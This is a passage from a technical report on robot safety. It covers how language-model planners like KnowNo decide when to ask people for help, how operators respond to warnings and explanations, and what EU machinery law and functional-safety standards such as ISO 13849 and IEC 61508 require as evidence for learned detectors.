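2. The model receives the five options as a multiple-choice question. The probability it gives to each letter becomes that option's score.
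3. KnowNo keeps every option whose score passes the threshold, which is 0.21 in this example.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks.

Ren and colleagues give these scores:

| Possible next action | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.44 | yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.41 | yes |
| Put the plastic bowl in the recycling bin | 0.08 | no |
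| Put the metal bowl in the landfill bin | 0.03 | no |

Two options remain, so the robot asks "Which one, plastic or metal?" and the user chooses plastic. If the scores had been 0.70 for the metal bowl and 0.15 for the plastic one, the robot would have heated the metal bowl without asking.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, the method used to bound the errors of camera networks in the section on TaxiNet. Ren and colleagues collected 400 example requests with known right answers and recorded the model's score for each right answer. For a target of 85 per cent, they set the threshold low enough that about 89 per cent of the right answers pass it. The extra four points allow for an unlucky choice of examples. For tasks with several steps, they use the lowest score given to any right action in the task, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

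The multiple-choice format matters because language models give long sentences a low probability. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences instead of option letters, the robot asked for help with every request containing a vague number, such as "a few blocks", compared with 79 per cent of them when they scored letters.

### How often the robot asks

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on three real robot set-ups. In the first, a robot sorted toy food on a table over several steps, according to a person's tastes. In the second, a robot worked in an office kitchen. In the third, a pair of arms received only ambiguous requests, asked for help in nine of ten trials and succeeded in nine. In the sorting and kitchen tasks, Ren and colleagues also compared KnowNo with a simpler rule and with a robot that always takes the highest-scoring option. The simpler rule adds options from the highest score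 down until their scores add up to a fixed value.

| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | in 92% of tasks |
| Sorting, simpler rule | 76% | 72% | in 100% of tasks |
| Sorting, never asks | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | in 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | 87% | 75% | in 81% of tasks |
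| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | never |

KnowNo reached its target for plans in both tasks and asked fewer questions than the simpler rule. The kitchen robot still completed only 76 per cent of its tasks, because the target does not cover its low-level actions, which worked only about 86 per cent of the time.

How often the robot asks depends on the request and the model. In simulation, with a target of 85 per cent, the robot asked in 18 per cent of tasks when the request used an unusual word for an object and in 69 per cent when it left a direction open, as in "next to the bowl". With GPT-3.5, a weaker model for this purpose, the kitchen planner still chose the right plan in 87 per cent of cases, but it asked in 86 per cent of them. The guarantee therefore still holds with a poor model, but the robot asks more often.

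### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers how often the set contains the right action, averaged over all requests, so the robot may not ask about every ambiguous one. In one test, a Coke and a Sprite stood on a counter with two drawers, and the request was to put "the soda" in "the drawer". KnowNo kept only one option, the Coke in the top drawer. The person happened to want this, so the test counted as a success. Ren and colleagues attribute the result to the model's bias towards top drawers.

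Suppose one request in ten does not specify the drawer, and in half of those the user means the middle one. A robot that always picks the top drawer fails in 5 per cent of all requests, well within an allowance of 15 per cent. The average can also hide failures on rare, dangerous requests. If 2 per cent of requests involve the microwave, the robot could get all of them wrong and still meet its target.

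Ren and colleagues also require that the text describe the objects correctly, that the robot be able to carry out the chosen action, and that the person answer faithfully. The person must also halt the robot if none of the options is right. In the kitchen, if one answer in ten were wrong, the share of correct plans could fall from 87 to about 80 per cent, below the target. If a user answers "the metal one", the robot puts a metal bowl in the microwave, because KnowNo has no rule against it. Preventing this requires a checker with explicit rules, such as VIRF.

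A planner's success can depend heavily on the answers it gets to its questions. In a small test in *OntoPlan* (2026), a planner based on an ontology reached the goal in 8 of 10 ambiguous tasks when users answered its questions, but in only 1 of 10 when it received the same automatic reply every time.

KnowNo also has no deadline for answers. A robot arm at a table can wait because standing still is safe there, but some users may not answer at all. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) describes a robot that estimates the probability that the person will help and does more of the work itself when the estimate is low. In one session, the estimate fell to 0.05 after two refusals. The robot then explained that it could not use scissors, the person helped twice, and the estimate rose to 0.8. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains an exploring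 robot to predict whether help would be useful, by measuring how much new area it covered after earlier interventions.

### Later versions of the method

Several groups have tried to reduce the number of questions the robot asks or to handle failures that KnowNo does not cover. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, retrain the language model itself. When both the right action and a wrong one pass the threshold during training, the model is penalized by the amount by which the highest-scoring wrong action exceeds the threshold.

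They tested this with a small model that moves an agent through a grid to carry out missions such as "put the yellow ball next to the red key". With a target of 95 per cent, the agent asked a question at 9.7 per cent of steps, compared with 12.7 per cent after ordinary training, and both versions produced correct plans in 98.7 per cent of missions. About half the missions needed no questions. The target has a large effect on the person's work, since the same model asked at 1.0 per cent of steps with a target of 85 per cent and at 13.3 per cent with a target of 96 per cent.

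These rates are not comparable with KnowNo's. The grid missions identify their objects by colour, so a question usually means that the model is weak, whereas in a kitchen the user may want the robot to ask. In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) built a set of 1,000 ambiguous kitchen requests that separates questions a robot should ask, such as which mug the user prefers, from those it should not, such as whether to wash the vegetables for a salad. They consider an obvious question less of a nuisance where safety is involved. They tested KnowNo and two related methods with four language models, and all had difficulty. They conclude that a model's scores are probably a poor measure of its uncertainty.

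Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. Their system, UPS, generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each with a learned model, and describes the outcomes in words. A vision-language model then scores these descriptions together with the option "none of the above". What happens next depends on the calibrated set:

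- A single movement: the robot carries it out.
- Several options: the robot asks what the user meant.
- Only "none of the above": a person guides the arm by remote control, and the robot learns from the correction.

UPS also makes the model list the user's possible intentions before it scores any movement. One request was to put a block in the hole on the side of the user's "dominant hand". If all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole, a model without this step strongly favours that hole, even though the user might be left-handed.

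On real robots, UPS reached its target of 85 per cent with fewer questions than other ways of scoring. In a task with cups, people had to intervene in 6 per cent of the robot's steps, compared with 10 per cent when they decided for themselves when to step in and 16 per cent when disagreement between several networks triggered the request. However, Yuan and colleagues count a question as a single step of intervention, which is far less time than a supervisor needs to stop other work, read the question and look at the scene. The guarantee also assumes that the descriptions of the predicted outcomes are accurate, and learned models produce both the predictions and the descriptions.

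### Explanations from reasoning agents

A supervisor may also want to know why the robot has just done something, and an agent with explicit beliefs and plans can report this. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose a design in which all sensor data pass through a BDI agent and a second component, the Explainer. The Explainer stores the data, the resulting beliefs, and the plan that each belief triggered. They have not yet built it.

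Their example is a rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste. On its way from Waypoint A to Waypoint B, it comes to believe there is an obstacle ahead and drives to Waypoint C instead. When the operator asks why, the Explainer reports the belief (an obstacle between A and B) and the rule (do not collide with obstacles).

An inspector can also ask about things the rover has not done, such as "Why can't you go to Waypoint X?" The agent tries out the instruction without moving and reports what blocks it, for example that X is too close to a storage drum on the map. This tests a safety rule in only one case, so it is narrower than model checking, and both methods cover only the agent's beliefs. If someone has moved a drum since the map was made, the rover may drive up to it even after passing the inspector's test.

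The report about the obstacle has the same weakness. If the camera network mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the Explainer produces the same text as it would for a real one. The text describes the agent's reasoning correctly, but an operator who reads "there is an obstacle ahead" may well close off the route.

Luckcuck and colleagues suggest adding an image of the supposed obstacle so that the operator can check it. This would let the operator recognize the shadow, but it would not help with an obstacle that the network missed, because the agent would have no belief about the obstacle to explain and no reason to send an image.

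### What a fuller message would contain

A supervisor can only judge a belief if the message also gives its source, its confidence and the evidence that would change it. For the rover, with invented figures, such a message might contain:

- Belief: there is an obstacle 2 metres ahead, on the route to Waypoint B.
- Source: the camera network, in the last four images. The laser scanner measures free space in the same place.
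- Confidence: in tests at this site, 6 of 20 such camera reports without support from the laser were right.
- What would change it: a laser reading of the same object, or an image from one metre further left that shows a clear floor.
- Without an answer: the rover drives to Waypoint C after 60 seconds.

This message gives the operator a reason to doubt that the obstacle is there and an easy way to check. The robot can produce it only if its knowledge base stores a source and a confidence with each fact, as in the screw-fastening example in the section on LISA. A count is more informative than "30 per cent" because it shows that the figure comes from only 20 tests, so the true share could be anywhere from about 12 to 54 per cent.

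*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) describes a study in which participants decide whether they want a robot arm to pour corn into a pan. They read that the robot's own estimate is 8 successes in 10 attempts, that it might spill the corn, and that it succeeded in 3 of 5 attempts at pouring milk. Three successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate of 80 per cent, although the two rates look contradictory.

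None of this reveals an obstacle that the sensors missed. A partial remedy is for the robot to report which areas its sensors have checked, and when. The operator would then see that the robot has not checked behind the fourth drum, which a list of its beliefs would not show.

Luckcuck and colleagues also warn that too much detail in an explanation can delay an operator's decision, and they recommend shorter explanations in an emergency. They cite two user studies, with 30 and 38 participants, on which explanations people prefer. In one, people may have preferred the explanations that mentioned the robot's goal simply because these were longer. The right wording also depends on the reader. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) notes that earlier research had not tested how people with different knowledge of the scene or the robot's controls respond to the same request for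 help.

### Experiments with drivers and operators

Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) tested a confidence display for automated cars in *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving*. In a simulator, 59 Swedish drivers rode in an automated car through snow. One group saw a continuous display of how well the car could cope, and the other did not. When drivers had to take over, those with the display did so faster on average. They also trusted the car less and spent more time looking away from the road.

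Looking away does little harm if the displayed confidence drops in time to call the driver back, but it is dangerous if the confidence stays high when the car's predictions are wrong. Until the last moments, the car in Tempe did not predict that Elaine Herzberg would be in its path, so a display based on its predictions might have shown nothing unusual.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of explanations for people who direct several unmanned vehicles. A software agent recommended two plans for each mission and marked one as its first choice. Each participant used three versions of the display. The first showed the plans, the second added the agent's reasons, and the third also added predicted outcomes and their uncertainty. In three of the eight missions with each version, the agent's first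 choice was wrong because the agent lacked outside information.

Participants made better decisions with the more detailed displays, and they trusted the agent more. Neither their workload nor their response time increased, although earlier studies had found such increases. These missions gave people time to compare two plans, so the result may not apply to a driver with a few seconds to react.

Trust fell in the experiment with drivers, who learned that snow was difficult for the car, and rose in the experiment with operators, who could check the agent's reasons. Both results can be good, so a rating of trust does not show whether a display works. It is more useful to measure how often people step in when the system is wrong and leave it alone when it is right.

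### False alarms and habit

People stop responding to warnings that are usually false. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, cites an estimate that 85 to 99 per cent of alarm signals on wards require no clinical action (*Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals*, 2013). It warns that staff become insensitive to the sound and may turn alarms down or off.

A robot with a good detector can easily reach such figures. Suppose one corridor crossing in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor detects 99 per cent of the dangerous crossings but raises an alarm in 2 per cent of the harmless ones. In 1,000 crossings it produces about 20 false alarms and one real one, so 95 per cent of its alarms are false. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would make about half of the alarms real.

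Questions add up in the same way. If ten kitchen robots each do 30 tasks a day and ask for help in 67 per cent of them, as KnowNo did, one supervisor receives about 200 questions, or one every 2.4 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Many would seem unnecessary, because the option with the highest score was right in about 62 per cent of kitchen tasks. Even if the robot asked in all of the other 38 per cent, its first choice would still be right in at least two out of five questions.

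When several options may be acceptable, Ren and colleagues present them in order of their scores, so a tired supervisor might easily get used to accepting the first. If the supervisor always does so, KnowNo performs the same as a robot that never asks, and the share of right plans falls from 87 to 62 per cent. The log would still record human approval for each uncertain action. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) notes that KnowNo does not address how to make its questions easy to answer.

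Over-reliance also affects what people notice without a prompt. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave participants a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. Participants with the aid missed about four in ten of the events it failed to announce. Those without it, using the same instruments, missed very few. A robot that usually asks when it is unsure may similarly lead its supervisor to take its silence to mean that all is well.

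The formats discussed here differ in what researchers measured, so the figures do not rank them:

| Format | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous display of confidence | takeover, trust, direction of gaze | faster takeover, less trust, more looking away |
| Reasons and predicted outcomes | decisions, trust, workload, response time | better decisions, more trust, no added workload |
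| Question with a short list | right plans, number of questions | 87% right instead of 62%, with questions in 67% of tasks |
| Alarm | share of alarms that need action | 1 to 15% in hospitals |

Colours and words such as "likely" are quick to read but leave the operator to guess the probability behind them. Showing the probability as a number avoids this, but only if the robot's scores are calibrated. Asking the operator a question has the advantage that the robot can wait for the answer if it is in a safe state.

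### A time budget for warnings

How early a warning must come depends on how long people need to take control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured this with 26 drivers in a motorway simulator. In non-urgent situations, drivers took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to resume control after a request. They would probably react faster to an urgent alarm, but they could still respond incorrectly.

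If a vehicle moves at speed v, the person needs T seconds to take over, and the brakes achieve the deceleration a, the warning has to come at a distance of at least

vT + v²/(2a)

The table applies this to the delivery robot (1 metre per second, braking at 2 metres per second squared) and to a car at 44 miles per hour that brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It assumes that the obstacle stands still and that the person brakes fully as soon as they have control.

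| Takeover time | Delivery robot | Car |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 seconds | 2.2 m | 65 m |
| 5 seconds | 5.3 m | 126 m |
| 25.7 seconds | 26 m | 533 m |

An obstacle one second away is 1 metre from the robot and about 20 metres from the car. Even the fastest driver in the study would have taken control 0.9 seconds after the car hit the obstacle, and a driver who needed five seconds would have been four seconds late. Changing the warning's colour, wording or sound cannot make up this difference, so a warning one second before impact cannot serve as a safeguard. The alert in Tempe came even later, 0.2 seconds before the impact.

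The delivery robot can stop by itself in 0.45 metres, including its reaction time of 0.2 seconds. It should therefore brake first and send its message afterwards, when the supervisor has time to read it. The car needs about 28 metres to stop, so full braking from 20 metres away would not prevent the collision. Braking without any delay would still reduce the speed at impact from 44 to about 23 miles per hour.

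## What machinery law and robot safety standards require as evidence

A robot that has to brake before its supervisor can react should come with evidence that it will brake in time. From 20 January 2027, manufacturers who sell robots in Europe will need such evidence under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The regulation replaces a 2006 directive and covers factory robots and machines like the delivery robot in the first section. It does not cover cars or machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, so many of the robots described so far fall outside it.

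The regulation sets goals and mostly leaves the methods to the manufacturer. Several goals resemble the safety properties that verifiers check:

- Errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations.
- Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after a stop command.
- The machine must not start unexpectedly.
- A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
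- If part of a protective device is missing or fails, the moving parts must stop or be unable to start.

The Safe-ROS interceptor, as its designers modelled it, would not meet the requirement about failed parts, because the robot keeps driving if the safety agent crashes. Under another clause, designers must avoid monitoring tasks that require lengthy concentration, such as the one Uber gave its operator in Tempe. If a goal can't be achieved given the state of the art, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible.

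### When an outside body must assess a learned detector

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves and then sign a declaration of conformity. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six higher-risk categories for which they need a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. Two of the six concern machine learning: safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that are sold separately, and machines with such systems built in.

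The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Engineers usually train a person detector before the sale and then freeze its weights, so it no longer changes in use. Cristal Standards (2025), a blog about standards, argues that frozen networks still count, because they evolved during training. This reading binds nobody, and the ordinary meaning of the word suggests behaviour that changes during use. The choice matters most to companies that build their own detectors:

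| | If frozen networks count as self-evolving | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Detector sold separately | A notified body must assess it. | A notified body must assess it, unless the manufacturer follows harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. |
| Detector built into the manufacturer's own robot | A notified body must assess the detector, but not the whole robot. | The manufacturer may assess the whole robot itself. |

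A product that meets a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. The right-hand column differs between the rows because the regulation lists person-detecting devices as separate products but does not list ordinary mobile robots. On the narrow reading, a robot maker could therefore avoid outside assessment of a network that would need it if sold separately.

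The regulation also restricts detectors that keep learning in the customer's building. It prohibits changes to settings or rules that could lead to hazardous situations, including changes the machine makes while it learns. Manufacturers must also make it possible to log new versions of safety software for five years.

### The amendment of July 2026

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also has requirements for AI in safety components, so two laws would have applied to the same detector. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, removed this overlap. The AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, on subjects such as training data, accuracy and human oversight, and these must apply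 by 2 August 2028. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the change was proposed late and remained contentious for a long time.

This leaves about 18 months in which the Machinery Regulation applies but the new AI requirements may not. No harmonised standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation were available in August 2026, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks. Manufacturers may use the standards written for the AI Act once they exist. In May, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until those standards exist, and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

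### From a safety function to failures per hour

Engineers set safety targets using two current technical standards, IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general and ISO 13849 for machinery. They first define a safety function, such as "stop the wheels before the robot touches a person". Under ISO 13849, they then assess how serious an injury would be, how often people are exposed to the danger, and whether those people can avoid it. These assessments determine the required performance level, from a to e. IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SIL) instead.

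If the delivery robot could seriously injure people and often meets them, but they can usually step aside, it needs level d, which corresponds to SIL 2. At this level, dangerous failures of the safety function must occur less than once in a million hours, or 114 years, of continuous operation.

If failures occur at a constant rate, an engineer who wants to show this by testing alone can apply the rule for clean trials from the section on LISA to hours. T hours without a failure then support an upper limit of about 3/T failures per hour at 95 per cent confidence. The last column assumes that the robot meets ten people an hour and that any missed person counts as a dangerous failure.

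| Performance level | SIL | Dangerous failures per hour, less than | Test hours without a failure | One robot running nonstop | Encounters without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 300,000 |
| b | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 3 million |
| c | 1 | 3 in 1 million | 1 million | 114 years | 10 million |
| d | 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 342 years | 30 million |
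| e | 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,420 years | 300 million |

A hundred robots would need 3.4 years to complete the test for level d. If one of them failed dangerously, the total would rise from 3 million to about 4.7 million hours. A significant change to the software could require restarting the test.

Engineers therefore calculate the hardware's failure rate from data about its parts. For example, suppose the parts of a stopping circuit together fail dangerously five times per million hours. If self-tests detect 90 per cent of these failures and stop the robot in time, the rate of dangerous failures falls to 0.5 per million hours, which is within the limit for level d. Using two independent circuits can reduce the rate further, provided that no single cause, such as a power surge, disables both.

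This calculation covers only random hardware faults. A programming error is present from the start and causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it arise, so IEC 61508 sets requirements for how engineers specify, write and check software. It recommends formal methods at SIL 2 and 3, and more strongly at SIL 4.

A network that overlooks a person in a dark coat fits neither category well. The hardware works and the program runs as written, but the weights produce the wrong output. Showing that such misses are rare requires tests with people. The 3,000 encounters without a miss in the section on LISA support an upper bound of one miss in 1,000 encounters. At ten encounters an hour, that bound is one miss in 100 hours, or 10,000 times the limit for level d.

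### Standards for industrial robots and robots that balance

ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robot arms. Part 1 covers the robot and part 2 the complete installation, because the same arm is more dangerous with a blade than with a soft gripper. A robot that works near people without a fence may, for example, limit its force so that contact does not injure anyone, or monitor the distance to people and stop before it touches them. The 2025 edition incorporates detailed rules for both methods from the earlier ISO/TS 15066.

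The distance rule resembles the ground robot's formula. Suppose an arm moves at 1 metre per second, its safety system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm then needs 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop. If the person's speed isn't measured, the rule uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. In 0.5 seconds, the person covers 0.8 metres and the arm covers 0.3 metres. The system must therefore trigger the stop when they are at least 1.1 metres apart, plus an allowance for the person's reach and for measuring errors. Functional safety requirements cover how reliably the system triggers the stop. The 2011 edition required level d by default, while the new edition specifies the required level for individual safety functions.

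IEEE 7009-2024 covers what a robot should do after a fault. It describes how to develop fail-safe mechanisms and rate how safely an autonomous system fails, on a scale from weak to strong. For most machines, the usual response is to stop and cut the power, which the Machinery Regulation requires for a normal stop.

A two-legged humanoid falls over if its power is cut. In a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, a safety engineer warns that a falling humanoid can crush a person. The founder of Neura Robotics, which makes a 176-pound humanoid, says that after a fault his robot tries to regain its balance and, if it cannot, collapses onto itself. To rely on this claim, a buyer would need results from tests that include falls from awkward positions and falls with a load in the robot's hands.

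No finished standard specifies such tests yet. ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, and in June 2026 it listed the standard as a committee draft under consultation. According to the report in Mint, the expert panel expects to publish it by mid-2028. DIN, the German standards institute, plans to adopt it as a European and German standard. The standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict access, so it will not cover humanoids in homes.

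### May a learned detector be the safety function?

The planned specification ISO/IEC TS 22440 deals with AI in functional safety. The scope of part 1, as DIN gives it, distinguishes three cases:

1. AI forms part of the safety function.
2. A safety function without AI protects people from a system that uses AI.
3. Engineers use AI to design, develop or verify a safety function.

The comment period for the draft of part 3, which contains examples, closed in April 2026, according to *ISO/IEC TS 22440-3 ED1*, a project record at the Serbian standards institute (ISS). The published document on the subject, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report and does not set requirements. So although a manufacturer can ask a notified body to assess a learned detector, neither has a finished specification of how much evidence is enough.

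A laser scanner is easier to certify because its task is defined in measurable terms. The product standard for safety scanners, IEC 61496-3, prescribes test objects, including nearly black ones that reflect little light. If the scanner detects these within its protective field, the manufacturer does not have to show that it recognises people. But a scanner usually measures in a single plane, often near the floor, where it can detect a person's legs but not a head under a humanoid's moving arm. Makers of humanoids therefore have good reason to want camera-based detection.

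Whether a detector counts as an addition depends on what its reports allow the robot to do. Suppose a certified scanner stops the ground robot from the earlier section 1.4 metres from anything in its path, and a camera network slows the robot when it recognises a person 5 metres away. If the network misses a walking person, the robot approaches at full speed but the scanner still stops it in time, so the safety function does not depend on the network.

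The robot may now stop too often for cupboards and pallets. The designer could shorten the scanner's threshold to 0.41 metres whenever the network detects no person, which is enough for fixed obstacles. But if the network misses a person walking towards the robot, 0.41 metres is much too short. This change makes the network part of the safety function, so its misses count towards the limit for level d, even though the robot still has a certified scanner.

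The makers' claims of 2026 concern this second use. NVIDIA announced Halos for Robotics, a safety system of chips and software, and said that the humanoid maker Agility is building Halos into Agility's system for detecting people. An NVIDIA director told Mint that Halos stops the robot when conditions are unsafe and lets it keep working when they are safe. Letting robots keep working makes them more productive, but people can be harmed if the system fails to detect them. Mint also reports that, for now, Agility's robots at an auto-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage.

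NVIDIA describes part of its chip as "SIL 3 capable", which means the hardware is suitable for a SIL 3 function if everything else in that function also qualifies. It does not show how often a network running on the chip fails to detect people. NVIDIA also says it is the convenor for IEC 61508 and TS 22440. Companies often help write the standards for their own products, but NVIDIA's role is another reason to wait for independent test results.

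The law does not prohibit a learned detector as the only safety function. But if a miss could seriously injure someone, the evidence for level d cannot currently be obtained, and the detector should remain an addition that can only make the robot more cautious. A light, slow robot that can hardly hurt anyone may need only level a. A hundred such robots could complete the 30,000 test hours in less than two weeks, though the result would apply only to places and people like those in the test. The mailing-list post *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* mentions the view that rules below SIL 1 should not be too strict, but suggests asking developers for solid proof that their concept is valid.

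### Where a formal proof fits in a safety case

A safety case is an argument that divides a safety claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. For the delivery robot, the main claim might be that, while moving, it touches a person less than once in a million hours.

| Smaller claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| A robot that keeps the required distance can always stop in time. | Formal proof, as for the ground robot |
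| The program orders a stop whenever the scanner reports an obstacle within that distance. | Model checking, and tests that the installed program matches the model |
| The scanner reports every person in its field in time. | Tests with standard objects, and the scanner's certificate |
| The electronics rarely fail dangerously. | Hardware analysis |
| The brakes reach the assumed deceleration. | Tests on the actual floors with a full load, and maintenance records |
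| People do not approach faster than assumed. | Observations on site and field data |
| A learned detector rarely misses people, if safety depends on it. | Tests on people, and field data |

The proofs support only the first two claims, but they make the others more precise. The distance formula shows which quantities the engineer has to measure. If the manufacturer fits weaker brakes, the brake tests and the scanner's threshold have to change, but the proof does not.

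A proof about one part of a robot cannot make up for a weak claim about another, because the rates of dangerous failure add up. Suppose the hardware contributes 0.5 dangerous failures in a million hours and the proofs reduce errors in the decision logic to practically zero. If safety also depends on a detector that missed nothing in 3,000 test encounters, the tests still cannot rule out 10,000 misses in a million hours, and the hardware and decision logic barely affect the total.

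If the detector is an addition, its misses no longer count in the sum, but the formula still assumes how fast people move. If it allows for walking at 1.5 metres per second and someone runs at the robot once in 10,000 hours, the assumption fails 100 times in a million hours. Some of these people may reach the robot before it stops. If the engineer allows for a higher speed, the robot has to stop further away from everyone or drive more slowly.
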